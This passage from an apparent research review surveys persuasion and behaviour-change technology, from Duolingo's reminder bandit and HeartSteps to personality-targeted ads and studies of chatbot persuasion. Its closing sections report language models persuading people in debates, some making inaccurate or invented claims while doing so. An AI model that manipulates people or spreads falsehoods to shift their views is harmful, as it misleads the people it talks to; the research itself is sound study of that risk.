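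The usual evidence for the cycle is a list of successful products. Fortune (2017) says that Instagram fits it perfectly, and Penguin's *Hooked* includes case studies of a Bible app and a fitness app. These examples show that the four steps can describe a popular product, but showing that the steps made it popular would also require looking at products that followed them and failed.

### A language app's daily reminder

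Both models fit the reminder that a language-learning app sends each evening:

| Part of the model | In the app |
|---|---|
| Motivation (Fogg) | Wanting to speak the language, or not wanting to lose a streak |
| Ability (Fogg) | Having the time and energy for a short lesson |
| Prompt (Fogg) | The reminder |
| Trigger (Eyal) | The reminder at first, and later boredom or guilt |
| Action (Eyal) | Opening the app and doing a lesson |
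| Variable reward (Eyal) | A bonus whose size the learner can't predict |
| Investment (Eyal) | The streak, a count of days in a row with a lesson |

The best-known reminders of this kind come from Duolingo, which used to choose pre-written messages at random. Its engineers replaced this with a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses from the same options and learns which work best. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler would try many machines and then mostly play the ones that paid out. Duolingo counts a reminder as successful if the learner completes a lesson, and its published data record whether the learner responded within two hours.

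The engineers started with about 200 million past reminders. They couldn't simply count the lessons that followed each message, because messages about streaks go to people with streaks, many of whom would have practised anyway. They therefore compared each message only with others sent to the same kind of learner. They also found that messages lost their effect with repetition, so the algorithm temporarily lowers the score of a message the learner has just seen:

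$$\text{score} = s - c \cdot 2^{-d/h}$$

Here *s* is the message's usual advantage over the alternatives, *c* is the penalty for repeating it immediately, *d* is the number of days since the learner last saw the message, and *h* is the number of days the penalty takes to halve. If *s* is 1, *c* is 2 and *h* is 10, the message scores 0 after ten days and 0.5 after twenty.

Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles, who developed the algorithm, reported in 2020 that it raised daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%. They tested ways of choosing between reminders, so the results don't show how much people would have practised without any. The test also didn't assess Fogg's action line or Eyal's cycle, because the algorithm doesn't estimate motivation or ability. According to the newsletter Normcore Tech, the measures Duolingo tracked were daily users, lessons completed and return visits,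 none of which shows how much of the language people learned.

### Different reasons for the same lesson

Two learners may be equally likely to open the app tonight, one because she enjoys Spanish and the other because he would feel guilty about breaking his streak. They could occupy the same point on Fogg's chart, but self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards, distinguishes their motivations. Hers is intrinsic, meaning she finds the activity itself rewarding, while his is extrinsic, meaning he does it for a separate result.

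According to self-determination theory, people stay motivated when an activity meets three needs: autonomy (feeling that they have chosen it), competence (feeling that they are good at it) and relatedness (feeling connected to other people). Extrinsic motives differ in how far a person has made them their own. Someone who studies Spanish to talk to their grandmother has an extrinsic motive, because they are working towards a result, but they care about that result. The theory predicts that this learner will persist longer than someone who studies out of guilt.

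A designer who accepts this might let learners choose their own topics and turn off reminders, even if fewer people practised the next day. Nikos Ntoumanis and colleagues (2021) combined 73 studies of health programmes based on the theory. They found a modest benefit on average, but it varied a lot between programmes.

### Whether rewards weaken interest

Self-determination theory also predicts that rewarding people for something they enjoy can make them enjoy it less, an effect often called crowding out. In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this with nursery-school children who liked drawing. Some were promised a certificate for drawing, some got one as a surprise and some got nothing. One to two weeks later, the children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% to 18% for the other two groups.

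Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan combined 128 such studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). The main measure was how long people kept doing the activity when they were free to stop and no longer expected a reward. The effects are in standard deviations:

| What earned the reward | Effect on free-choice behaviour | Effect on stated interest |
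|---|---|---|
| Taking part in the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Completing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Doing the task well | −0.28 | No significant fall |

If behaviour followed a bell curve, an effect of −0.40 would mean that a randomly chosen rewarded person did less of the activity than a randomly chosen unrewarded person about 61% of the time. Positive feedback, such as praise, instead increased free-choice behaviour.

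Other psychologists disputed this. Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded from their own 1994 meta-analysis that the harm was small and easy to avoid. Deci, Koestner and Ryan called that analysis seriously flawed in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001). Robert Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron had also produced two new meta-analyses. In *The undermining effect is a reality after all* (1999), Deci, Ryan and Koestner replied that one of these meta-analyses confused having control over an outcome with feeling like the source of one's own actions.

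The two sides disagreed less about the data than about what to conclude from them. The critics' later work also found that rewards harmed motivation when people expected a tangible reward for an interesting task and the reward depended little on how well they did it. But the critics found that rewards increased motivation for dull tasks, and they objected to a general warning against rewards. In a language app, the effect of rewards may therefore depend on whether the learner already found the lessons interesting.

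### Points and streaks

Most of these experiments used rewards such as money, prizes or certificates, so they are only indirect evidence about points and streaks. A streak resembles a reward for completing a task, because the learner knows in advance that a lesson will extend it. It also resembles positive feedback, because it shows the learner how consistently they have practised. Self-determination theory predicts that a streak will harm motivation if the learner feels pressured by it and help if it makes them feel competent, but lesson counts alone can't show which applies.

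Elisa Mekler and colleagues (2017) asked people to label pictures and gave some participants points, levels or a leaderboard. Those participants produced more labels than people using a plain version, with no detectable change in intrinsic motivation. This result is reassuring about short sessions, but it may not apply to streaks, which can last for years.

The laboratory experiments looked at what people did after the reward had ended. A streak ends when the learner misses a day, so any loss of interest should show then. Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch (2023) found that people were less likely to continue an activity after an app highlighted a broken streak than after it highlighted an intact one. The streak may have weakened their interest in the activity, or they may just have been disappointed. Either way, the finding suggests that an app should judge a streak partly by how many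 people come back after losing one.

### Stages of change

The transtheoretical model, which James Prochaska and Carlo DiClemente developed by studying smokers, divides change into five stages: precontemplation, contemplation, preparation, action and maintenance. Ekstrand and Willemsen suggested that a recommender could use these stages to choose its advice. It might raise awareness among people who haven't thought about changing and offer a personal plan to those preparing to change. For people who have already changed, it should avoid suggestions that might cause a relapse. They proposed this for future systems and did not test it.

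Kate Cahill and colleagues (2010) reviewed 41 trials of stage-based programmes to help people stop smoking. Only four compared the same programme with and without the stages, and these found no clear advantage in using them. Robert West (2005) objected that the boundaries between stages are arbitrary. A smoker who plans to quit within 30 days may be in the preparation stage, while one who plans to quit in 31 days is still in contemplation. People may still need different help at different times, but an algorithm could learn this without sorting them into five stages.

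### Matching energy advice to ability

A Dutch recommender called the Saving Aid represents people and tasks on a single scale. It uses the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that gives the probability that a person does a certain thing:

$$P = \frac{e^{\theta-\delta}}{1+e^{\theta-\delta}}$$

Here *θ* is the person's ability and *δ* is the difficulty of the energy-saving measure. This is the same logistic function that feeds use to predict clicks. The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 88% when the measure is two units easier, and 12% when it is two units harder.

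The researchers estimate an energy-saving measure's difficulty from how few people have adopted it, and a person's ability from how many measures they have adopted. Putting the right-sized pan on a ring is easy, while installing a small wind turbine is the hardest measure. "Ability" here includes motivation, because the researchers assume that people who care more about saving energy will take harder steps. Fogg's chart puts motivation and ability on separate axes.

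*Beyond "one-size-fits-all" platforms* tested an early version with 79 measures. In a study, 196 users rated the tailored advice more highly than several kinds of untailored advice. But tailoring didn't increase the total savings that people chose, and neither did later additions such as showing how many other people had adopted a measure.

In *Goal setting and signposting in a rasch-based recommender system*, Oonk, Starke and Willemsen (2025) tried to fix this by adding goals. They asked 202 people about 19 randomly chosen measures, estimated each person's ability, and then showed them the 20 measures closest to that ability. Half the participants first picked a yearly savings goal of 600, 1,200 or 1,800 kilowatt-hours. The team also varied whether the site emphasised energy, money or carbon dioxide.

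Participants chose an average of 7.5 measures. Four weeks later, those who returned said they had carried out or started an average of 2.1 of them, for a saving of about 315 kilowatt-hours a year. Goals made no significant difference to the savings people chose or reported. People who saw carbon figures chose measures that would save about half as much as those the others chose, but that gap had disappeared four weeks later. Only 23% of participants owned their home, so many of them probably couldn't carry out the measures that save most. Everyone received tailored advice, so the study can't show how much of the 315 kilowatt-hours was due to tailoring.

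Part of the difficulty is that the formula estimates whether a person with a given ability already does something, not whether advice would lead them to start. People removed an average of 10.3 suggestions because they were already doing them, which is unsurprising when the system picks measures that people like them have about a 50% chance of having adopted. To choose advice that changes behaviour, a system needs to estimate what difference the advice would make.

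### Randomising every prompt

Health researchers developed a way to measure this difference for phone prompts. Klasnja and colleagues (2015) argued that theories of behaviour are too coarse to determine exactly when an app should send a message. They proposed the micro-randomised trial, in which software decides at random, many times for each person, whether to send a prompt. Researchers compare what people do shortly after a prompt with what they do when the software sends nothing. Because each person contributes data both with and without prompts, a small group can provide thousands of comparisons.

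The first trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, followed 44 inactive adults for six weeks. Five times a day, the app sent a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to break up sitting, or nothing. There were over 9,000 of these occasions, though the app had to skip some, such as when someone was driving. On average, a suggestion of either kind added 35 steps to the 253 people otherwise took in the next half hour, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Walking suggestions added 59 steps, and suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

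The averages don't show how steeply the effect declined. At the start of the study, a walking suggestion added 271 steps over the next half hour, more than doubling people's activity, but the effect shrank as the weeks passed. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* found the same pattern among university students. Sending them any message increased their daily steps by 729 at first, but the effect faded.

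A micro-randomised trial measures the effect of one prompt over a short period. Someone who walks at lunchtime because of a prompt may skip the walk they would have taken after dinner. According to *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, a later HeartSteps trial lasted a year, but everyone in it had the app. Such a trial can show which prompts work at which moments, but without a comparison group it can't show whether the app made people more active over the year.

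### A bandit that allows for fatigue

Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, used data from the first trial to build an algorithm for the second version of the app, which they designed for people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, it decides whether to send a walking suggestion. Its reward is the logarithm of the steps taken in the next 30 minutes, so going from 50 steps to 100 counts as much as going from 500 to 1,000. The algorithm estimates the treatment effect, which is the difference a suggestion makes to the expected reward:

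$$r(s,1) - r(s,0) = f(s)^{\top}\beta$$

The left side is the expected reward in situation *s* with a suggestion, minus the expected reward without one. On the right, *f*(*s*) is a short list of facts about the situation, such as the person's location and how much they have used the app, and *β* measures how much each fact changes the effect. Suppose a suggestion normally adds 0.3 to the reward, but 0.1 less when the person is at home. The effect at home is then 0.2, or about 22% more steps.

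A good predictor of behaviour doesn't necessarily predict the effect of a suggestion. In the first trial, the number of steps someone had taken in the previous half hour was a very good guide to how many they would take in the next, but it didn't significantly predict how much a suggestion would help. The team therefore used this step count to predict activity and left it out of *f*(*s*).

To allow for fatigue, the algorithm keeps a running total called the dosage:

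$$x_{t+1} = \lambda x_t + e_{t+1}$$

The value of *e* is 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision and 0 otherwise. The team set *λ* at 0.95, so a suggestion's contribution to the dosage halves in a little under three days. If the app sent a suggestion at every opportunity, the dosage would approach 20.

The algorithm then estimates how much activity it would lose in future by sending another suggestion now:

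$$\eta(x) = \gamma\,[H(x,0) - H(x,1)]$$

*H*(*x*, 0) is the expected total of later rewards if the app stays silent, *H*(*x*, 1) is the total if it sends a suggestion, and *γ* is the discount factor. The app sends a suggestion with a probability equal to its confidence that the immediate effect is greater than this future cost:

$$P(\text{send}) = \Pr\{f(s)^{\top}\beta > \eta(x)\}$$

Suppose the estimated effect of a suggestion is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the future harm from sending it is 0.05, the algorithm calculates a 93% probability that the suggestion is worth sending. If recent suggestions have raised that harm to 0.25, the probability falls to 31%. The app keeps the probability of sending between 10% and 80%, so it would send the suggestion 80% of the time in the first case and 31% in the second. These limits ensure that the algorithm keeps learning and that researchers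 can analyse the data afterwards.

With *η* set to zero, this would be an ordinary bandit that optimizes only for the next half hour. The fatigue term is a substitute for full reinforcement learning, which would need far more data than one person can provide. It needs less data because it assumes that a suggestion affects the future only through the dosage. The algorithm therefore can't account for the benefit of a suggestion that starts a lasting habit of walking after lunch.

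### A trial with 13,463 Fitbit users

*Personalized HeartSteps* describes an algorithm for sending prompts, but a trial is needed to compare such algorithms with simpler methods. *NudgeRank* (2024) reports that a health app sent daily personalised messages to 84,764 randomly selected users for 12 weeks. These users took 6.17% more steps than users who got no messages. No group received unpersonalised messages, so the result doesn't show whether personalisation helped. People who opened at least three messages walked 4,445 steps a day, compared with 2,491 for those who opened none, but active people may be more interested in messages about activity.

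The most informative recent trial is from Google. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, randomly divided 13,463 American Fitbit users into four groups for 60 days in 2024. One group got no messages. The other three got one a day from the same collection, but the software chose the message and its timing in different ways:

- The random group got a random message in the morning or afternoon.
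- The fixed group got messages based on a survey about what stopped them from being active.
- The bandit group got whatever an algorithm predicted would most increase their steps over the next 24 hours, except that 20% to 30% of the time it chose at random in order to learn.

The survey followed COM-B, a theory in which behaviour depends on capability, opportunity and motivation. COM-B divides each of these in two, giving six possible barriers. If someone scored 2 out of 5 for planning and 4 for physical ability, the fixed system sent them planning messages three times as often as ability messages.

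The researchers analysed 7,711 people who had enough step data and had walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day before the study. Their average was 5,618. The bandit group's advantage in extra daily steps was:

| Compared with | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 (not significant) |
| Survey-based messages | 238 | 135 (not significant) |

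An extra 210 steps is about two minutes of walking, or 4% of what people did before. The team considers this worthwhile across a large population if it lasts, but the trial can't show that it does, and the advantage was already shrinking. None of the four comparisons the team had chosen as its main test, all in the second month, was statistically significant. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) conclude, in the version the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* accepted in August 2026, that the adaptive approach outperformed the fixed rules, but the evidence for this is good for the first month and weak for the second.

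The sample was 86% female, and the analysis left out over 40% of the people who had enrolled. It kept 59% of the bandit group and 55% of the group without messages, so some of the difference between those two groups could reflect who stayed.

The survey-based messages did no better than random ones in either month. Messages about physical opportunity were especially unpopular, because many relied on people having pavements or stairs nearby. A survey taken on the first day also can't show that someone has no time on Tuesdays. This result counts against a fixed rule based on COM-B, but not necessarily against the theory. The bandit chose from messages that behavioural scientists had written with the theory in mind, and it used the survey answers as part of its data.

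### Motivation as a single level

An app that represents motivation as one level at one moment can't tell whether a user is motivated by interest or guilt. A message that makes a learner feel guilty may get them to do a lesson tonight but lead them to delete the app next month. Fogg's chart would show only the lesson. HeartSteps accounts for some of the later harm, but its dosage measure counts a friendly suggestion and an irritating one equally. When someone ignores a prompt because they are looking after a sick child, an app using either approach may record only that the prompt failed.

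Designers can reply that a small model is easier to test and improve. The 90-day HeartSteps trial allowed at most 450 decisions per person about walking suggestions, and step counts are noisy, so an algorithm with dozens of psychological variables would learn very little about any of them. The first trial showed that people tire of prompts, and the next version included a term for this. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) say in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* that the third version will try to improve how people feel about physical activity instead of maximising their steps. They cite evidence that these feelings better predict whether people stay active. The new version will also pair walking suggestions with something pleasant.

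This reply is convincing for anything the researchers measure. Google's trial showed that a sensible rule based on a respected theory worked no better than random selection, and nobody could have learned this from the theory alone. But the bandit's reward was steps, and only 27% of participants answered the final survey on capability, opportunity and motivation, so the trial provides little evidence about whether people came to like walking more.

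The planned ADAPT trial, described in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), will follow 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients for about 36 weeks. Researchers will randomly decide which patients get prompts from a learning algorithm and, separately, which get a component aimed at intrinsic motivation. They can then estimate the effect of each and whether the two work better together, although with 150 patients they will probably detect only fairly large effects.

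## Personality traits, emotions and persuasion profiles

In Google's exercise trial, messages matched to the barriers users had reported in a survey worked no better than random ones. Advertisers and political campaigns have tried to match messages to more general personality traits. They assume that an appeal that persuades one kind of person will fail with another, and that software can tell the two kinds apart without asking them.

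### Estimating personality from Likes

Few people would fill in a Big Five questionnaire before seeing an advert. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that software could estimate the scores from Facebook Likes. They used data from more than 50,000 volunteers who had taken a personality test and shared their Likes. The researchers compressed each person's Likes into 100 numbers, which captured the pages that tend to attract the same people, and predicted each trait with a weighted sum:

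$$\hat{E}_i = b_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{100} b_k x_{ik}$$

Here *Ê<sub>i</sub>* is the estimated extraversion of person *i*, *x<sub>ik</sub>* is the *k*-th of that person's 100 numbers, and *b<sub>k</sub>* is a weight that the software learns from people with known test scores. The estimates correlated 0.43 with the test scores for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.30 for the other three traits.

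If software predicts extraversion with a correlation of 0.40 and the scores follow bell curves, it will sort 63% of people correctly into a more extraverted half and a less extraverted half. A coin toss would sort 50% correctly.

*Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, which tries to help people detect messages aimed at their personality, repeats the claim that, with 300 Likes, an algorithm can judge someone's personality more accurately than their spouse can. The claim comes from Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), who reported an average correlation of 0.56 for the computer and 0.49 for friends. Even with a correlation of 0.56, the software would put 31% of people on the wrong side of the median for a trait. Accuracy was also measured against people's descriptions of themselves, so the software counts as accurate even when it reproduces their mistakes.

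Even a perfectly accurate personality score would describe only a person's average behaviour. Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that personality scores rarely correlate more than about 0.30 with what people do in a particular situation. William Fleeson (2001) had people report their behaviour several times a day for about two weeks. A typical person was sometimes very outgoing and sometimes very reserved, though their average stayed stable from one week to the next. A trait score may therefore be a good guide to someone's behaviour over a month but a poor guide to their mood when an advert appears.

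Other systems infer types directly from behaviour. In *Research on Conversational Recommender System Considering Consumer Types*, Luo, Fang and Sun (2026) sort shoppers into four types by how thoroughly they compare options and how much they know. Their software treats a long decision time as a sign of caution, though an interruption could also cause the delay. Using the types improved recommendations on three datasets, but the theory behind them doesn't determine how a system should treat each type. The paper prescribes fewer questions for "expert" shoppers in one part, but elsewhere gives questions more weight than recommendations for the same group.

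### Three advertising campaigns on Facebook

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested personality matching on more than 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes but not by their traits, so the researchers calculated the average extraversion of the people who liked each page, then chose the ten pages with the highest averages and the ten with the lowest. "Making People Laugh" was on the extraverts' list, and the science-fiction series "Stargate" was on the introverts'.

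The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to 3.1 million women for a week and led to 390 purchases. The researchers aimed two sets of ads, one designed for introverts and one for extraverts, at both audiences. The table shows purchases per 100,000 women reached:

| Audience | Ads for introverts | Ads for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | 11.4 | 14.4 |

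Overall, women were 1.54 times as likely to buy when the ad matched their audience's personality, or about five extra purchases per 100,000 women. Matching made no difference to how many women clicked.

The second campaign promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness. It reached 84,176 people, and those who saw a matching ad were 1.31 times as likely to install the app as those who saw a mismatched one. The effect came mainly from the less open audience, 0.96% of whom installed the app after the matching ad and 0.41% after the mismatched ad. The more open audience showed no significant difference.

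The third campaign advertised a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who were introverted on average. An ad about winding down after a hard day led 0.37% of people to install the game, compared with 0.32% for the company's usual ad, which promised intense action. No extraverted audience saw these two ads, so the calmer one may have worked better regardless of personality. Matz and colleagues report further evidence that this isn't the whole explanation.

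A personality-matched ad may sell more for reasons other than personality. The result for the beauty retailer held after the researchers controlled for age, but women who like "Stargate" may share tastes or shopping habits that affect their beauty purchases more than introversion does. The link between a Like and a trait can also change. Matz and colleagues suggest that liking "Game of Thrones" may have indicated introversion when the series began, but less so once it was widely popular.

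### The dispute over who saw the ads

In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that nobody had randomly assigned people to the ads. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects which members see each ad, and favours those it predicts will respond. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people, a problem that marketing researchers call divergent delivery.

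An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, whichever ad they see, introverted women who regularly shop for beauty products buy at a rate of 30 per 100,000, and other introverted women buy at a rate of 5. If regular shoppers make up 40% of the women who see the first ad and 12% of those who see the second, the ads will appear to produce 15 and 8 purchases per 100,000. These rates are close to the real ones for introverts, although neither ad in the example is more persuasive.

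In their *Reply to Eckles et al* (2018), Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms could threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that they were unlikely to explain these results. The beauty campaign rules out the simplest version of the objection, that one ad reached keener shoppers in both audiences. That ad would then have sold more to both, but each audience bought more after seeing the ad matched to it. However, Facebook's software could have found a different group of keen shoppers for each combination of ad and audience. In the less open audience for the crossword app, one ad reached 18,210 people and the other only 8,926, whereas an even random split would have produced similar numbers. The campaigns make it plausible that matching had an effect, but can't show how large it was.

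Researchers can avoid the delivery problem by showing people ads in a survey, where they control who sees which ad. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues used ChatGPT to write iPhone ads for different personalities. In one study, people rated an ad as more effective when it matched their own openness or extraversion. People one standard deviation more extraverted were willing to pay $33 more for the phone in the ad written for extraverts. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) found that ads matched to people's openness kept their persuasive advantage after people were warned about the targeting. However, people who rate an ad highly in a survey may not buy the product.

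### What Cambridge Analytica claimed

The British consultancy Cambridge Analytica worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 American election. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said it had built a model to predict the personality of every adult in the United States. In 2018 journalists revealed that the researcher Aleksandr Kogan had collected Facebook data for the company through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed the app, but it also collected data about their friends, and Facebook estimated that Cambridge Analytica might have obtained information on up to 87 million people.

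The misuse of data is well documented, but there is no good evidence that the personality profiles changed the election. Britain's data protection regulator examined the company's records and reported in 2020 that the methods were mostly familiar. The regulator thought the company's predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models, and found that some of the company's staff had also doubted the predictions. Members of the Trump campaign said they hadn't used the profiles, though they had reasons to play down the company's role.

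No published experiment compares voters who saw the company's personality-based ads with similar voters who didn't. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigning and estimated that contact and advertising had, on average, about zero effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. If an ordinary political ad changes almost no votes, an ad matched to personality that is one and a half times as effective will still change very few.

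### Cialdini's principles and persuasion profiles

Some persuasion systems sort people by the kind of appeal they respond to instead of by personality. The usual list of appeals comes from the American psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* (1984) grouped the tactics of salespeople and fundraisers under six principles:

| Principle | People are more likely to agree when |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity | They have received something first |
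| Commitment | The request fits what they have already said or done |
| Social proof | Many other people are doing the same |
| Authority | An expert recommends it |
| Liking | They like the person asking |
| Scarcity | The thing is rare or running out |

Cialdini described general tendencies, but Kaptein and Eckles (2012) found that people vary widely in how they respond to his principles, and that a principle that helps on average can backfire with some people. Kaptein and colleagues proposed that a system keep a persuasion profile for each user, a record of which kinds of appeal have worked on that person.

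A profile shouldn't rely too heavily on a few responses, so one common method starts with the average for all users and gradually adjusts it for each user. Suppose reminders citing an expert work 10% of the time, and the designers give this average as much weight as 20 messages. If a user responds to three of the first ten reminders, the estimate for that user rises to (2 + 3)/(20 + 10), or about 17%, rather than to 30%.

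Kaptein and colleagues (2012) tested persuasion profiles based on a questionnaire in a small two-week experiment with 73 people who received text messages about snacking. Those whose messages used the persuasion principles they seemed most susceptible to cut their snacking more than those who got random or deliberately mismatched messages.

A profile based on past responses doesn't require a theory of why someone responds to experts. This makes it flexible, but its designers can't tell in advance whether it will work in another setting. A person who trusts doctors about snacks may not care what a critic thinks of a film. Kaptein and Eckles discussed a different worry in 2010, about profiles that do carry over. A company could learn which appeals work on someone in one setting and use them in another for a purpose that person would never have agreed to.

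In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) report two studies comparing AI-written and human-written ads. In the first, the ads were matched to openness or neuroticism, and the 400 participants were almost evenly divided, choosing the AI's ads 51.1% of the time. In the second, the ads were based on authority, consensus, scarcity and "cognition", and the 800 participants preferred the AI's ads 59.1% of the time. They describe the AI as matching human writers at personalisation and surpassing them at persuasion. But both studies compare AI with human authors, so they don't show whether matching an ad to a trait or using one of Cialdini's principles made it more persuasive.

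### Two routes to persuasion

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the early 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about a message. People who have the motivation and ability to do this take the central route and judge the message's arguments. Others take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert. An expert's endorsement may therefore work on someone one day and fail the next, depending on how carefully they are thinking. In Fogg's model, "motivation" and "ability" refer instead to acting on a prompt.

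In a 1981 experiment with Rachel Goldman, Petty and Cacioppo had students listen to a case for a compulsory final exam. Some students believed their university might introduce it the following year, and others in ten years. The quality of the arguments mattered more to students who might have to take the exam, while the expertise of the source mattered more to the others.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) point out in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* that personalisation could help if it makes a message seem relevant enough to think about. But under the same theory, it could also backfire, because people are more likely to reject a weak argument when they think harder about it.

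The model is difficult to apply because the same feature can serve different functions. An actor's shiny hair, for example, is a cue in a car advert but evidence in a shampoo advert. Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson argued in 1999 that people use a single process, treating both cues and arguments as evidence, and that the arguments in most experiments were just longer and harder to follow than the cues. On either view, a system that stores a fixed "responds to experts" score ignores how much attention the person is paying.

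### Recommenders and chatbots that infer feelings

Unlike personality traits, which last for years, feelings can change during a song. Hasan and Bunescu reviewed 207 papers and grouped recommenders by the kind of feeling they are designed to detect. These kinds include emotions, moods and attitudes. Attitudes are lasting judgements, such as liking a band, and software can extract them from written reviews. A mood needn't be about anything in particular, so mood-aware systems usually infer it from behaviour, listening history and circumstances such as the time of day.

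Even if a system identifies a person's mood correctly, it still has to select what to recommend. After a stressful day, one person may want relaxing music, while another wants an upbeat film. A sad listener may want a sad song or a cheerful one. The system can learn from each person's past choices, but it is then learning what they choose in certain circumstances, and may not need to classify those circumstances as a mood.

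Bodily signals are also ambiguous. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on facial expressions and found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl for other reasons. A fast heartbeat could come from anger, excitement or climbing stairs.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue with 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations in which the chatbot disputed one of their opinions, and it received the readings in two of them. During the first half of the session, before participants knew the chatbot was receiving their readings, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, people moved towards its position 53% of the time with the readings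 and 26% without.

Only the chatbot with the readings was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. No version combined these instructions with false readings, so the experiment can't show that accurate readings caused the higher ratings. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the readings, and this more assertive style may have contributed. Wei and colleagues treat the readings as ambiguous context and don't claim that the chatbot identified emotions correctly. After they told participants about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant, but these ratings always came from the second half, when people may have been tired or bored.

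### Debates with personal data

A language model can write a separate message for each person in seconds, while advertisers once had to write one for each group. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested this kind of tailoring in 600 online debates with 900 people. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, against another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

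The researchers compared the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent, using debates between two people without personal data as the baseline:

| Opponent | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% (not significant) |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% (not significant) |

Newspapers and other researchers often took this as evidence that personal data make AI more persuasive. That claim depends on the comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data, which the original paper reported as statistically significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026 the researchers published an *Author Correction* that put the p-value at 0.07. The estimated advantage was 48.7%, with a margin of error from a 2.9% disadvantage to a 127.6% advantage. GPT-4 with personal data clearly did better than the human opponents,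 but the experiment doesn't establish that the data were the reason.

Caffier and colleagues also got mixed results with real, though tiny, donations. In two experiments with about 650 Americans each, people read six appeals from cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Either a language model or a person wrote each appeal, and aimed it at everyone, at the reader's own group, or at a very different group. The groups were defined by a combination of age, gender, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, the clearest effect was that appeals aimed at a very different group did worse. In the second, appeals aimed at the reader's own group raised more money. The model's appeals raised slightly more than the human ones in both experiments.

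The negative effect of mismatched appeals matters because software that infers people's traits will often be wrong. Caffier and colleagues knew which group each person belonged to, while a company would have to guess from their Likes.

### More information or more personalisation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest comparison of what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about political issues, for about nine minutes on average, and measured agreement on a 100-point scale. Some of the models knew the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some conditions also their age, gender and politics. The researchers estimated how much each change to the chatbot added to its effect:

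| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, in open models | 2.32 |

The reward model resembled those used to train assistants on approval, except that it predicted changes in belief. Telling a model to use facts and evidence increased persuasion about five times as much as personal information did, and no form of personalisation added more than one point. Some psychological strategies, such as framing an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

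The extra information was not always true. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, its accuracy fell but its persuasiveness didn't significantly change.

Other experiments have had similar results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) found that political messages GPT-4 had tailored to readers were no more persuasive than its generic ones. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found that chatbots arguing for a presidential candidate relied mostly on facts and evidence. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political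 Persuasion*, report that talking for about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

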